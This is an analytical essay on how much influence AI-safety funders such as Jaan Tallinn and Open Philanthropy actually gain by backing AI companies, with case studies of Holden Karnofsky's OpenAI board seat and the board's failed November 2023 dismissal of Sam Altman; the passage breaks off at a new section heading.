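# Discounting Expected Influence When Safety Funders Back AI Companies

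## What does a safety funder hope to gain by backing an AI company?

Some of the companies that build the most capable AI systems took early money from people who feared what such systems might do. Jaan Tallinn, an engineer who made his fortune from Skype, invested in DeepMind and later in Anthropic. Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation in San Francisco, gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017. Both are safety funders, meaning donors or investors who support an AI company at least partly to make its conduct safer. Such funders expected a say in what the companies did, but it is hard to judge how much that say will be worth before committing the money. One rule of thumb is to value it at a small fraction of what it appears to be worth.

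### Who the funders are

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). In November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and it reports having directed more than $4 billion since 2014 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Tuna and Moskovitz remain its best-known donors. According to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Good Ventures has no staff of its own, so the couple rely on Coefficient Giving for advice on where to give.

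Most of Open Philanthropy's spending on AI risk went to researchers. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) gives a figure of $336 million for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Funding a company that is building advanced AI needs a different justification.

Tallinn's justification is the easiest to state. By the time of Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* (2023), he had put more than $100 million into more than 100 startups, in order, he said, to "displace money that doesn't care". He had sat on DeepMind's board before Google bought the company, and in 2021 he led the $124 million first round at Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and others founded after leaving OpenAI. Moskovitz joined that round too. On the physicist Steve Hsu's podcast Manifold in 2024, Tallinn gave the strategy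 two aims, to have a voice in the company and to crowd out investors who do not care, and one constraint, which was to avoid speeding the company up. For that reason, he said, he was always a small investor. (This sits a little awkwardly with leading a $124 million round.)

It is hard for a safety funder to win concessions from an AI company without also speeding up its work. If the company could have raised the same sum elsewhere, the funder's money speeds nothing up, but the company has little reason to concede much in return. If the company badly needs the money, the funder can bargain harder, but it is also helping to build technology it considers dangerous.

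Open Philanthropy wanted more than influence from its grant to OpenAI. In its published case for the grant, Open Philanthropy (2017) argued for close involvement with the few industrial groups explicitly working toward transformative AI, meaning AI that could change the world profoundly. It thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It expected such a partnership to produce more safety research inside the company and give that research more legitimacy outside it. It also hoped to understand the field better, form relationships with top researchers, and be well placed if policy discussions suddenly became urgent. Several of these benefits do not require power over the company. A funder who loses every argument in the boardroom may still learn a great deal about AI research, so a discount on influence should not reduce the value of that learning by the same amount.

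### Who controls a company

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) describes how this works in startups backed by venture capital firms. The investors ask for board seats to reduce their risk, and they take preferred shares, which carry extra rights, often including a veto over certain major decisions. Through the board they can hire and fire senior managers, approve pay and budgets, and help decide whether to sell the company. Founders can lose much of their control. In one lawsuit the paper cites, the venture firm Sequoia had come to own 60% of the startup NetScaler, while NetScaler's founder was left with 3%.

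A nonprofit has no shareholders. Its directors must serve its stated purpose, and in the United States a state attorney general oversees them. In many nonprofits, the directors also choose their successors. When a nonprofit controls a company, as OpenAI's did from 2019, its board has authority over the company's management. Investors may then have billions of dollars at stake in the company but no vote over who runs it.

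A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests but need not put that purpose first. Enforcement is also weak. Under the law of Delaware, where both Anthropic and OpenAI have incorporated, only shareholders can sue over a neglected purpose, and in a company without publicly traded shares they must together hold at least 2% of the stock. A small safety investor may therefore need allies among larger investors whose returns the lawsuit would threaten. Shareholders also elect the directors, unless the charter gives that right to somebody else. Anthropic's charter lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake, elect a majority of the board.

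### What the money can buy

A board seat is the most visible thing a funder can gain. It brings a vote, access to the board's papers and the chance to argue before a decision is made. A single director has no veto, however, and on a board of seven their vote decides the outcome only when the other six split evenly. Directors also owe legal duties to the organisation, so a funder cannot simply instruct the person it proposed. Tallinn declined a seat at Anthropic for a related reason. He told Manifold in 2026 that he saw a conflict of interest and that the seat would have interfered with his work with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit he co-founded that campaigns on AI risk. According to Semafor, he argued instead for Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy, whom he trusted to represent his worries.

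A board observer attends meetings and usually reads the board papers, but cannot vote. Hsu said on the same podcast that he thought Tallinn had an observer seat at Anthropic. Tallinn did not dispute this, but said that each stakeholder had less of a voice as the board grew, and that the company now moved so fast that anyone who did not live nearby struggled to follow events.

An investor helps choose a company's directors if its shares carry votes; otherwise it has little more than a claim on the money. How much a funder invests is a poor guide to whether it gets votes. For example, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put $500 million into Anthropic, about four times the size of the company's entire first funding round, for shares with no vote.

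Funders can also write rights into a contract, such as a veto over a sale, regular reports, or notice before some kinds of decision. Somebody has to be willing to enforce these rights, and later investors may want them removed. Fan and Nguyen note that when a startup has to raise money on worse terms than before, early investors may have to exchange their preferred shares for ordinary ones and accept a new board that the new investors control. A donor to a nonprofit is in an even weaker position because a grant buys no shares, so any say the donor gets must come from a written agreement or the recipient's goodwill.

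Information and personal standing are harder to value. A company gives up little by sharing non-public information with a funder, who can then at least object in time. Good standing with a company's leaders may give a funder more influence than any formal right while it lasts, but no contract can guarantee it. In 2026 Tallinn described his relations with the heads of the leading AI companies as pretty good, but said in the same conversation that he had not spoken to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, for about two years.

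Funders give an AI company their public endorsement as well as money. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that a company that asks for a sum it hardly needs must be getting something else, namely this endorsement. A commenter objected that OpenAI already had famous founders and all the talent it wanted, so it had little use for an endorsement. Hoffman's point has some force even if he misjudged that deal, because a funder gives its endorsement on the first day and cannot easily withdraw it, whereas any influence it gains comes over years.

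### Having the right and making it stick

Most of the items above are forms of formal authority, the legal right to decide. Practical authority is the ability to enforce a decision when staff, investors or partners oppose it. For example, the coach of an amateur football team has the formal authority to drop the star striker, but lacks the practical authority to do so if the other ten players refuse to play without him.

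People can also have practical authority without formal authority. A respected adviser with no vote may get a product launch postponed because the chief executive listens to them. Promises of influence usually describe formal authority, because it can be written into legal documents and announced in press releases. But a funder needs practical authority on the few occasions when the company would rather not do what the funder wants.

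### The rule of thumb

The rule is to value promised influence at a small fraction of its face value unless there is a specific reason to trust it. Face value is the effect the influence would have if it lasted and worked every time the funder needed it. Expected influence is the effect the funder should predict, averaged over possible outcomes, and the discount is the gap between the two. At a 90% discount, a funder who would pay $10 million for influence that always worked should pay no more than $1 million for the promised influence.

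A specific reason to expect a funder's influence to last is a feature of the arrangement that should survive pressure, such as a veto the company cannot remove, or a board that has already overruled its chief executive and made the decision hold. The founders' sincerity is a much weaker reason, because sincere founders may still face investors, rivals and employees who want something different five years later.

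A funder can discount the influence it expects to gain and still back an AI company. Open Philanthropy wrote in 2017 that in this field it was generally willing to spend a lot for a relatively small chance of a very large impact, which is already a kind of discounting. The remaining disagreement is over how large the discount should be.

People with first-hand experience have published views that are close to the rule but don't amount to it. In *AI firms mustn't govern themselves, say ex-members of OpenAI's board*, Toner and McCauley (2024) recalled being cautiously optimistic when they joined that board, but had since concluded that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They were arguing for regulation, and did not estimate how much influence a funder gains from a board seat. Tallinn came closer to the funder's problem when he told Manifold in 2026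 that he does not think he can make a company do something it does not want to do. But he was describing his own position, and it would be a stretch to read a general discount into the remark.

Tallinn's experience shows how hard influence is to detect. In April 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", and said he was disappointed that Anthropic and other AI labs he had funded had not signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in frontier AI work. Anthropic replied that its policy is not to sign petitions. Yet in the same interview Tallinn called Anthropic far more safety-conscious than any other lab he had seen. Three years later the company held back the release of a powerful model, Claude Mythos, and Tallinn praised its restraint. When Hsu asked whether he had played a part in that, he answered "not directly". Influence is the difference between what a company does and what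 it would have done without the grant, investment or seat. A company can behave as its funder would wish for unrelated reasons, so good conduct alone is no evidence of influence.

This rule discounts influence because it may fail, whereas economists usually discount a future benefit because it comes later. Delay matters here only because it gives the influence more time to fail. Somebody who cares about 2040 exactly as much as about today would still apply the rule, because the seat may be gone by then or may prove useless when it is needed.

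The rule is also separate from the charge that safety money did harm by speeding up the race to build advanced AI. Tallinn shared some of that concern when he backed Anthropic. He was glad to see a safety-focused company but worried that another competitor meant proliferation. A funder could have all the influence it was promised and still regret helping the company grow, or have no influence and do no harm because other investors would have supplied the same money. A full assessment of any grant or investment must estimate both influence and harm, and the discount applies only to the influence estimate.

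Much of the evidence on how large the discount on expected influence should be comes from three episodes, which differ in who held power. At OpenAI from 2017, it was a funder with a single board seat. In November 2023, it was OpenAI's whole board, which had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive. DeepMind's founders had no such right and had to bargain for their independence with Google, which already owned the company.

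## What did Open Philanthropy's seat on the OpenAI board achieve?

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit little more than a year old. OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy, would join its board. He stayed until 2021. Nobody seems to have published an example of a decision that OpenAI made differently because he was there. That doesn't show he achieved nothing, since boards meet in private, but anyone judging the seat has to rely on the terms of the grant, the dates, and the recollections of people who had a stake in it.

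### What the grant was for

Open Philanthropy thought ordinary support for OpenAI would probably do some good, but wrote that the case for this grant "hinges on the benefits we anticipate from our partnership". It mainly wanted a role in OpenAI's approach to safety and governance. Karnofsky and one other, unnamed director would jointly oversee OpenAI's work in those areas. Karnofsky planned to visit the office about once a week for staff meetings and other discussions. There he expected to press for alignment research where there was promising work to do, intensive study of the policy problems AI might cause, and high-quality basic research.

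The money was general support, which a nonprofit may spend on anything that serves its purpose. OpenAI had first approached Open Philanthropy about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing the partnership. A grant tied to safety research would have been easier to check, since a funder can count the researchers hired and read their work, whereas the value of the partnership depended on how often Karnofsky could change his colleagues' minds.

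Open Philanthropy explained that it made this grant much bigger than its others in the field because OpenAI would quite likely be an extraordinarily important organisation if transformative AI arrived within about twenty years. It thought nobody could plan well for more than a decade ahead, so it wanted to be close enough to react. It was also comfortable with the share of OpenAI's income it was providing, because OpenAI had other large sources of money. That is reasonable for a charity that doesn't want its grantees to depend on it, but a funder that hopes to be listened to is in a weaker position when the grantee can manage without it.

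The page ended by disclosing that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both then researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. (In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit, announced that Christiano was returning to join its board.) Open Philanthropy expected the existing relationships between the two organisations to help them talk productively. It described OpenAI's leaders as highly aligned with its own values and knew of no clear disagreement with them, though it said it would not be surprised if some arose. OpenAI's staff reviewed the page before publication, so blunt doubts about OpenAI were unlikely to appear there.

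### From Karnofsky to Toner

Karnofsky had only one vote on the OpenAI board, so anything he achieved there required persuading other directors. His share of the votes also fell as the board grew. In *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, the essayist John Loeber reconstructed the membership from tax filings and archived web pages. Karnofsky was one of six directors at the end of 2017. After Elon Musk left in February 2018, he was briefly one of four, and the other three were all founders of OpenAI. By May 2021 he was one of nine. These numbers are a little uncertain because OpenAI's own records conflict. On one day in March 2019, it published two lists of directors that disagreed.

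The three years of payments ended in early 2020, and Karnofsky stayed on the board. It is unclear how long he was entitled to stay, because Open Philanthropy's published terms limited the payments but did not specify how long the seat would last. Loeber thought the seat looked permanent. A reader who commented on the timeline replied that the deal had covered only three years and had long since expired. Karnofsky later described it as a seat "for a few years", which fits the reader's version better.

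During Karnofsky's last year or so on the board, some of OpenAI's researchers tried to have Sam Altman removed. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Before Altman’s Ouster, OpenAI’s Board Was Divided and Feuding*, quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist, who went on to form Anthropic, and several colleagues took their case to the board, failed, and left. This is the best-documented occasion in Karnofsky's time when directors had to consider a serious challenge to the chief executive. Nothing public shows what he did about it. He may have supported the researchers and lost, stood aside because of his ties to them, or thought that Altman should stay. Each possibility would lead to a quite different estimate of what the seat was worth.

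Karnofsky resigned from the board in the autumn of 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest. Daniela Amodei, by then his wife, had helped to start Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. The relationships that Open Philanthropy had counted as an advantage in 2017 had thus led to its director's departure. OpenAI made no announcement at the time. Loeber dates the change from OpenAI's website, which dropped Karnofsky's name between October and November.

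Helen Toner had joined the board in September. She had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, and Loeber inferred that Karnofsky had picked her to replace him. That is plausible, but recommending a successor whom the other directors accept gives a funder much less power than the right to appoint one. OpenAI (2021) introduced her as an expert on AI policy from Georgetown University, mentioned Open Philanthropy as past experience, and did not suggest that the seat belonged to anybody. Toner lost her seat after the board tried and failed to dismiss Altman in November 2023, and no nominee of Open Philanthropy replaced her. So Open Philanthropy had probably lost control of the seat by the time Karnofsky left it, perhaps when the grant ran out in 2020, and after that had at most a sympathetic director.

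### The questions Open Philanthropy set itself

Open Philanthropy planned an informal review every year and a deeper one at the end of the grant's three years, when it would consider a renewal. By April 2024 it had added no findings from these reviews to its page about the grant, and any it published elsewhere are hard to find. But it did say in advance what questions it would ask, and outsiders can try to answer some of them.

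One question was whether OpenAI would still be among the few leading AI research groups, and it plainly was. Open Philanthropy had forecast well, picking out one of the organisations that would matter most five years before ChatGPT made this widely obvious. OpenAI's importance made any influence over it more valuable, but did not show that Open Philanthropy had any.

Another question was whether the partnership had led to "concrete differences in OpenAI's activities" or to changes in Open Philanthropy's own thinking. The fullest public answer comes from comments about the grant that Open Philanthropy's donor Dustin Moskovitz had posted by April 2024 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can. There is little reason to doubt that he wrote them, since the account is in his name and has also posted about Cari's part in their giving and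 his own position as a major donor. He wrote that Karnofsky was "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them. Moskovitz was not sure how much more anyone could legally share, and he noted that it is generally very hard to establish what difference a single director made.

He is right about the difficulty, and confidentiality may well be hiding some successes. But he describes what Karnofsky did at meetings without saying what OpenAI did as a result. The most obvious possible results are weak evidence of Karnofsky's influence. OpenAI did alignment research during his tenure, but Amodei and Christiano were already working there when he arrived. In July 2023 the company promised alignment a fifth of the computing power it had then secured, and some defenders took this as evidence that the grant had worked, but Karnofsky had left the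 board nearly two years earlier.

The largest governance decision of Karnofsky's tenure was the creation of a for-profit company in 2019. According to a timeline that OpenAI (2024) published during its legal fight with Musk, its leaders had agreed by the summer of 2017, a few months after Karnofsky joined, that a for-profit was the next step. He was jointly responsible for overseeing governance, so he presumably had views on this. The nonprofit's board controlled the new company. A director in his position might have fought for this safeguard, but Altman and the others may equally have intended it from the start. We would probably learn more about the value of the seat from an account of how the board settled on that structure than from anything now public.

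Open Philanthropy also planned to assess how closely its views matched those of OpenAI's leaders. In 2017 it could not name a clear disagreement. By 2021, people closely tied to it had tried to remove OpenAI's chief executive and had founded a rival company. We can't infer from this what Karnofsky thought of Altman, but the agreement of 2017 had not lasted.

Renewal of the grant was to depend on whether OpenAI seemed a significant force for good, or whether Open Philanthropy's involvement was tangibly helping it become one. Open Philanthropy seems not to have renewed it. By early 2020 Microsoft had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, and a charity offering another $10 million a year would have had little bargaining power.

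### Who got the better of the deal?

The grant had critics from the start. In April 2017, Hoffman wrote his argument about endorsement in reply to people who called the seat a bargain because $30 million was only 3% of the billion dollars OpenAI was expected to have. He worried mainly that someone deciding a year later where to put their money or effort would see OpenAI among Open Philanthropy's safety grants and assume the experts had settled the matter. He was less concerned about people who already knew the field. By his count, this grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

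Hoffman's readers offered kinder explanations. OpenAI may have wanted Karnofsky's advice anyway, and charging for the seat gave it a polite way to refuse other organisations. The three years may have been a trial, with more money to follow. Or the $1 billion may have been only a pledge, in which case $30 million might be a substantial part of what OpenAI could spend. Hoffman replied to the last point that if the donation did materially enlarge OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was helping to scale up an organisation that he thought was increasing the danger.

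OpenAI has said that as a nonprofit it raised less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else, according to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024). That total of around $135 million is far short of $1 billion, and Open Philanthropy's grant made up about 22% of it. Siviq, a website that compiles nonprofits' tax filings, puts OpenAI's total expenses for 2016 at $11.2 million, so the first $10 million from Open Philanthropy nearly matched the previous year's expenses.

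These figures weaken Hoffman's original argument, which relied on the money being trivial, but they also make the other half of the dilemma more pressing for Open Philanthropy.

Moskovitz gives a different reason to doubt that OpenAI demanded much in return for the seat. He wrote that young companies commonly give board seats to their major backers and don't consider this a large concession. He recalled Altman's attitude as closer to "we'd love to have you. no worries if not" than to a sale. This makes it less likely that OpenAI was desperate for the money or scheming for an endorsement. But it also suggests that Open Philanthropy had very little leverage, since Altman could be relaxed both about adding a director, who would be one voice among six, and about going without.

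The endorsement may have had its largest effect on recruitment. If researchers who worried about AI took the grant as a sign that OpenAI was a good place to work, and some of them went on to improve its models, their work could easily have been worth more than $30 million to the company. But OpenAI also offered exciting research and famous colleagues, so many of them might have joined anyway. Nobody appears to have tried to count how many joined because of the grant.

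### Would OpenAI have moved more slowly without the money?

Moskovitz put the chance that OpenAI would never have started without Open Philanthropy at effectively zero, which must be right, since OpenAI had already been operating since December 2015. He thought that without the grant, OpenAI would most likely have raised its next round and set up its for-profit company somewhat earlier than 2019. Alternatively, the original funders might have given more. He hoped the grant had slowed OpenAI down, and was quite sceptical that it had sped it up.

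The objection to this concerns OpenAI's runway, the time it could keep going before its money ran out. At the 2016 rate of spending, the $30 million grant would have lasted about two years and eight months. But OpenAI was growing fast. Siviq puts its 2018 revenue at almost $50 million, and if it spent $50 million a year, the grant would have lasted only about seven months. Seven months is the better estimate for the period just before the for-profit company appeared.

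Seven months can matter to a laboratory that depends on investors, because it needs impressive results before it approaches them. A commenter who pressed Moskovitz on this compared OpenAI's research to drawing balls from an urn. If each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of being a winner, meaning a model good enough to attract very large investments, the chance of at least one winner in *n* draws is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For $105 million, roughly what the nonprofit raised from everybody except Open Philanthropy, that is about 65%. With another $30 million it rises to about 74%. But if OpenAI could have called on $1 billion, the chance would have been above 99.9% with or without the grant. The numbers are invented, but they show that the grant's effect depends a good deal on how much other money was available.

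Moskovitz thought the urn was a bad analogy. As a director of Vicarious, another AI laboratory that Open Philanthropy had considered as a possible partner, he had watched many rounds of fundraising. In his experience, investors there did not wait for one spectacular success. Somebody had to get excited about the story, and smaller achievements kept the money coming. To replace the grant, OpenAI would have needed to raise only another $30 million, at whatever price, rather than persuade anyone to invest a billion. He added that in theory it could also have drawn on the "up to $1B" that its first funders had promised.

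His point about investors is persuasive, and he knew the business. The promised billion is less convincing. In an email reproduced by Fortune, Musk had written that he would cover whatever others did not provide, but he gave less than $45 million. He fell out with OpenAI's other leaders in the autumn of 2017 over who would control the planned for-profit, and left the board the following February. A year into the grant, OpenAI could not count on him to cover any shortfall.

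OpenAI's own timeline is better evidence for Moskovitz's view. Its leaders say they had realised by early 2017 that they would need billions of dollars for computing power. If so, they would have approached large investors even without the $30 million grant, which could change only when they did so and how strong their position was. The grant could have sped OpenAI up by paying for more experiments and so producing better results to show investors, or slowed it down by letting it put off the deals that would bring in far larger sums. It therefore most likely shifted OpenAI's progress by some months, and I would not put much weight on either side's guess about the direction.

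### A bad decision or a bad outcome?

Karnofsky defended the grant in a January 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. Patel asked him about the risk that some of his giving did harm, using OpenAI as the example. Karnofsky agreed that faster progress in AI is bad if nothing else changes, because it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought that OpenAI had also done good things and set important precedents, and that it probably cared more about the risks than whatever company would otherwise have taken its place. He called the question highly debatable.

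He then judged the grant separately from the company. He told Patel that much of the grant's purpose was to take part in OpenAI's early decisions, and that he believed this had been important and beneficial. He did not say which decisions. The published transcript garbles his overall verdict, but he seems to have meant that it was one of Open Philanthropy's better grants. He was not a neutral judge of his own work on the board, but he was one of the few people who had seen it.

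The argument grew harsher in 2024, after Altman survived his dismissal. Critics on internet forums said the outcome had been predictable, because companies rarely turn down enormous profits and a promise to behave altruistically means little once breaking it becomes lucrative and nobody can enforce it. One critic concluded that everybody involved in recommending the grant should stay out of future decisions about AI safety.

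Defenders pointed out that Open Philanthropy had paid for influence, so even if OpenAI had turned out badly, that did not prove the grant was a mistake. They added that the grant might now look like a success if Altman's dismissal had held. They also worried that a funder who loses their reputation over every failed bet will soon make only safe ones, and is seldom blamed for the good opportunities they pass up. Karnofsky had similarly told Patel that his job in general was to find ten things to try and accept that nine might "fail embarrassingly" for the sake of one great success.

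These points are fair, and they rebut the demand that people lose their positions over one bad result, but they don't fully answer the charge that the result was predictable. OpenAI was still a nonprofit in March 2017, so the commercial pressure was much less visible than it became later. But anyone who asked how a nonprofit would pay for computers on the scale of Google's could have foreseen some of that pressure, and OpenAI's leaders say they were already asking. A funder relying on a single vote had good reason to find out what would happen to that vote once large investors arrived.

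Other critics think the purchase was reasonable and blame Open Philanthropy for letting the seat go. Karnofsky could hardly have stayed after his wife co-founded a competitor, but Open Philanthropy did not have to lose the seat when he left. With a written right to nominate his successor, it could have chosen somebody with no connection to Anthropic, and could have done so again after Toner. It is hard to know whether OpenAI would have agreed to this in 2017. Altman's easygoing attitude might have made the right easy to ask for, or he might have politely declined both the condition and the money.

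Keeping the seat would have had some value, but perhaps less than these critics suppose. In May 2026, Toner testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media, and that she was used to the board not being informed about things (Daily Journal, *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*). She was one of nine directors when ChatGPT launched in November 2022. An Open Philanthropy nominee in her seat would also have had only one vote and would also have learned of the launch from social media.

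## Why could OpenAI's board not make its dismissal of Sam Altman last?

Open Philanthropy's nominee had one vote on OpenAI's board and had to persuade the other directors. On Friday, November 17, 2023, four directors, a majority of the board, dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. By the following Tuesday they had agreed to take him back and three of the four were giving up their seats, although no shareholder, court or regulator had overruled them.

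### Who had the votes

The nonprofit's board had authority over all of OpenAI, and Microsoft had no vote. OpenAI (2023) said in a statement on the day of the dismissal that most of the directors were independent of management and that the independent directors held no shares.

Few people dispute that a nonprofit's board may dismiss its chief executive. In the spring of 2026, a jury in Oakland heard Elon Musk's lawsuit accusing Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of betraying the nonprofit's purpose. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that choosing and evaluating the chief executive is a particularly important duty of a nonprofit's board, and that the board may properly dismiss one who is not advancing the mission. Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026), but lawyers hired by OpenAI's board to review the dismissal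 also concluded that the directors had acted within their discretion.

Getting a majority was harder. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, the board had nine members, so a dismissal needed five votes. Three directors left during 2023: Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn (not the Hoffman who criticised the 2017 grant); Shivon Zilis, an executive close to Musk; and Will Hurd, a former congressman who was running for president. Nobody replaced them, so four votes were now enough. The six remaining members were Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Helen Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley, and Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora.

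In an October 2025 deposition for Musk's lawsuit, Sutskever said he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year but had not planned it because it was not feasible. He was waiting until most of the directors were not obviously friendly with Altman, and the departures created that majority.

The same four directors might have failed a year earlier, because they would have needed one more vote from the three who later left, and it isn't clear they would have got it. Zilis testified that the release of ChatGPT without notice to the board was the first concern about Altman she raised internally, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), yet she also sent him a warm message after the dismissal. Altman later thanked Hurd for his help during the crisis. For years the board had the right to dismiss Altman, but whether it could use that right depended on a few resignations that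 had little to do with him.

### From the dismissal to the return

At the independent directors' request, Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that began by accusing Altman of a consistent pattern of lying and of setting his executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever sent the memo only to the three independent directors, by disappearing email, because he thought Altman would find a way to end their discussions if he learned of them. Field (2026) recounts in *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster* that on 16 November Sutskever and the three directors signed a document that terminated Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive.

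Altman was in a Las Vegas hotel the next day, about to watch a Formula One race, when he joined a video call and Sutskever told him he was fired. He asked whether he could do anything to help. (The scene comes from Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, as a Chinese business magazine retells it in 中国企业家杂志's *因“缺乏信任”被罢免的CEO，如何重返董事会？* (2026).)

The directors told the public only that Altman had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board", and gave no example. They also removed Brockman as chair of the board and announced that he would stay as an executive, but he resigned, and some senior researchers left. Microsoft's first response was mild. According to Fortune (2023), it promised that the change would not affect the partnership and said it remained committed to Murati and her team.

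On Saturday Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had lawyers start drawing up the paperwork for a new company to house OpenAI's people, according to trial documents reported by California Insider. Meanwhile, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup", as McCauley later testified.

Over the weekend the two sides negotiated over who would sit on the board if Altman came back. D'Angelo tried to get his colleagues to agree on new directors, but Altman and Nadella told him it would not work. Murati was by then helping Altman. She had told the directors she did not want to be interim chief executive unless they could make the decision look legitimate, and she rehired him while she still held the post. On Sunday the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of the video site Twitch. In a second statement,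 they stood by the dismissal and said Altman's lack of transparency had prevented them from supervising the company, but they still gave no example.

By Monday Nadella had offered jobs at Microsoft to Altman, Brockman and everyone else at OpenAI, and the staff had begun to sign a letter threatening to accept. 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report, counts more than 700 signatures from about 770 employees. Field gives more than 750, and on either figure at least nine in ten signed. Murati signed first, and Sutskever, who three days earlier had told Altman he was fired, also signed. According to Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026), Sutskever testified in 2026 that he had changed sides to try to keep the company from being destroyed.

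Even without Sutskever, the directors who wanted Altman gone had a majority, because Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo held three of the four board seats that remained after the removal of Altman and Brockman. They could have kept winning votes, but the company might have been left with almost no staff.

On Tuesday, 21 November, the board gave in and agreed to bring Altman back. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left, and D'Angelo stayed. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, took the third seat. Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat. The old board still won two concessions. Altman and Brockman returned as executives but not as directors, and OpenAI promised an independent review of what had happened. Altman regained his board seat the following March, when the review ended.

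### What each side could threaten

The employees could make OpenAI almost worthless by leaving. They also stood to lose a lot of money themselves. OpenAI paid them partly in equity, and in the autumn of 2023 it was arranging for them to sell some of it to investors. Press reports said the price would value the company at more than $80 billion. The sale was unlikely to go ahead if OpenAI lost Altman and most of its researchers.

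It would be unfair to attribute the letter to money alone. The signatories objected to how the directors had acted, and someone who spoke to a couple of them at the time was convinced that their frustration at getting no explanation was sincere. Sutskever testified that he had not worried about losing his equity. But employees had reason to sign whether they were angry about the process or worried about their shares.

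A threat to resign is usually hard to carry out, because an engineer who quits alone loses a salary and perhaps some equity while the company carries on. Microsoft's offer removed much of that loss, and the letter let hundreds of people commit together. Once most employees had signed, staying became the risky choice, since anyone who stayed might end up with shares in an empty company. Nobody knows how many would have left. Altman wrote afterwards that OpenAI had not lost a single employee, so the directors never tested the threat, but they would have been in serious trouble if even half of the signatories had meant it.

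Microsoft supplied the computing power OpenAI used to train and run its models, and by then it had committed about $13 billion. In an interview during the crisis, Nadella said Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them". According to Field and Lopatto (2026), he explained at the trial that he meant the computing power underneath OpenAI, the Microsoft products built on top of its models, and the service through which customers reached them. He also said he was trying to reassure people that things would not fall apart if OpenAI disappeared. Zilis took the phrase to mean complete control and called it terrifying.

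There seems to be no testimony that Microsoft threatened to cut off OpenAI's computing power, and it hardly needed to. Its contracts with OpenAI gave it access to the company's technology, so employees who moved to Microsoft could probably have resumed much of their work there. According to Hao's book, some of Dario Amodei's colleagues thought in 2019 that Microsoft's access went further than Altman had told them.

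Microsoft had its own reasons to avoid hiring OpenAI's staff. Hiring 700 people at OpenAI's rates would have been expensive, and a commentator in Fortune (2023) pointed out that Microsoft's minority stake gave antitrust regulators little to examine, which might have changed if the board had not backed down. Courthouse News reports that Nadella also feared Altman and Brockman would start a rival company or go to Google or Musk. He would rather have had them back at OpenAI than at Microsoft. The directors might have gotten better terms from him if they had been confident of this, but they had little time to find out because the staff were about to leave.

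OpenAI's other investors also had no vote, but they could refuse to buy the employees' shares or to pay for the next generation of computers. OpenAI needed billions of dollars, so it could not ignore them for long.

The directors' only threat in response was to let OpenAI collapse. Sutskever testified that executives told the board the company would collapse unless Altman returned, and that this would be inconsistent with the mission. Toner replied that it would be consistent with the mission. She had a point in principle, because a nonprofit that exists to make artificial general intelligence benefit humanity has no duty to preserve a company that endangers this goal. But if OpenAI had collapsed, its researchers would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, where no nonprofit's board could stop them. Sutskever said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which Toner would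 be right, but that these were not among them.

Sutskever testified that the directors also discussed a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. They held a call about it with Anthropic's leaders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, on the Saturday or Sunday. He was very unhappy about the idea, but he remembered the other directors as a lot more supportive, especially Toner. He said the talks ended very quickly because Anthropic raised practical obstacles, though he could not say what they were.

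Toner disputes part of this. Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition* quotes her denial that she arranged the call or that the other directors supported a merger. At the 2026 trial, she confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive of OpenAI, and said she had thought it "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options". Her two statements are compatible, because a director can consider an option without supporting it. The plan made some sense because Anthropic had managers and researchers who could run a leading AI laboratory, which the directors lacked. But OpenAI's staff were already angry about losing Altman and were unlikely to agree to work for their closest competitor.

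### Why the directors acted
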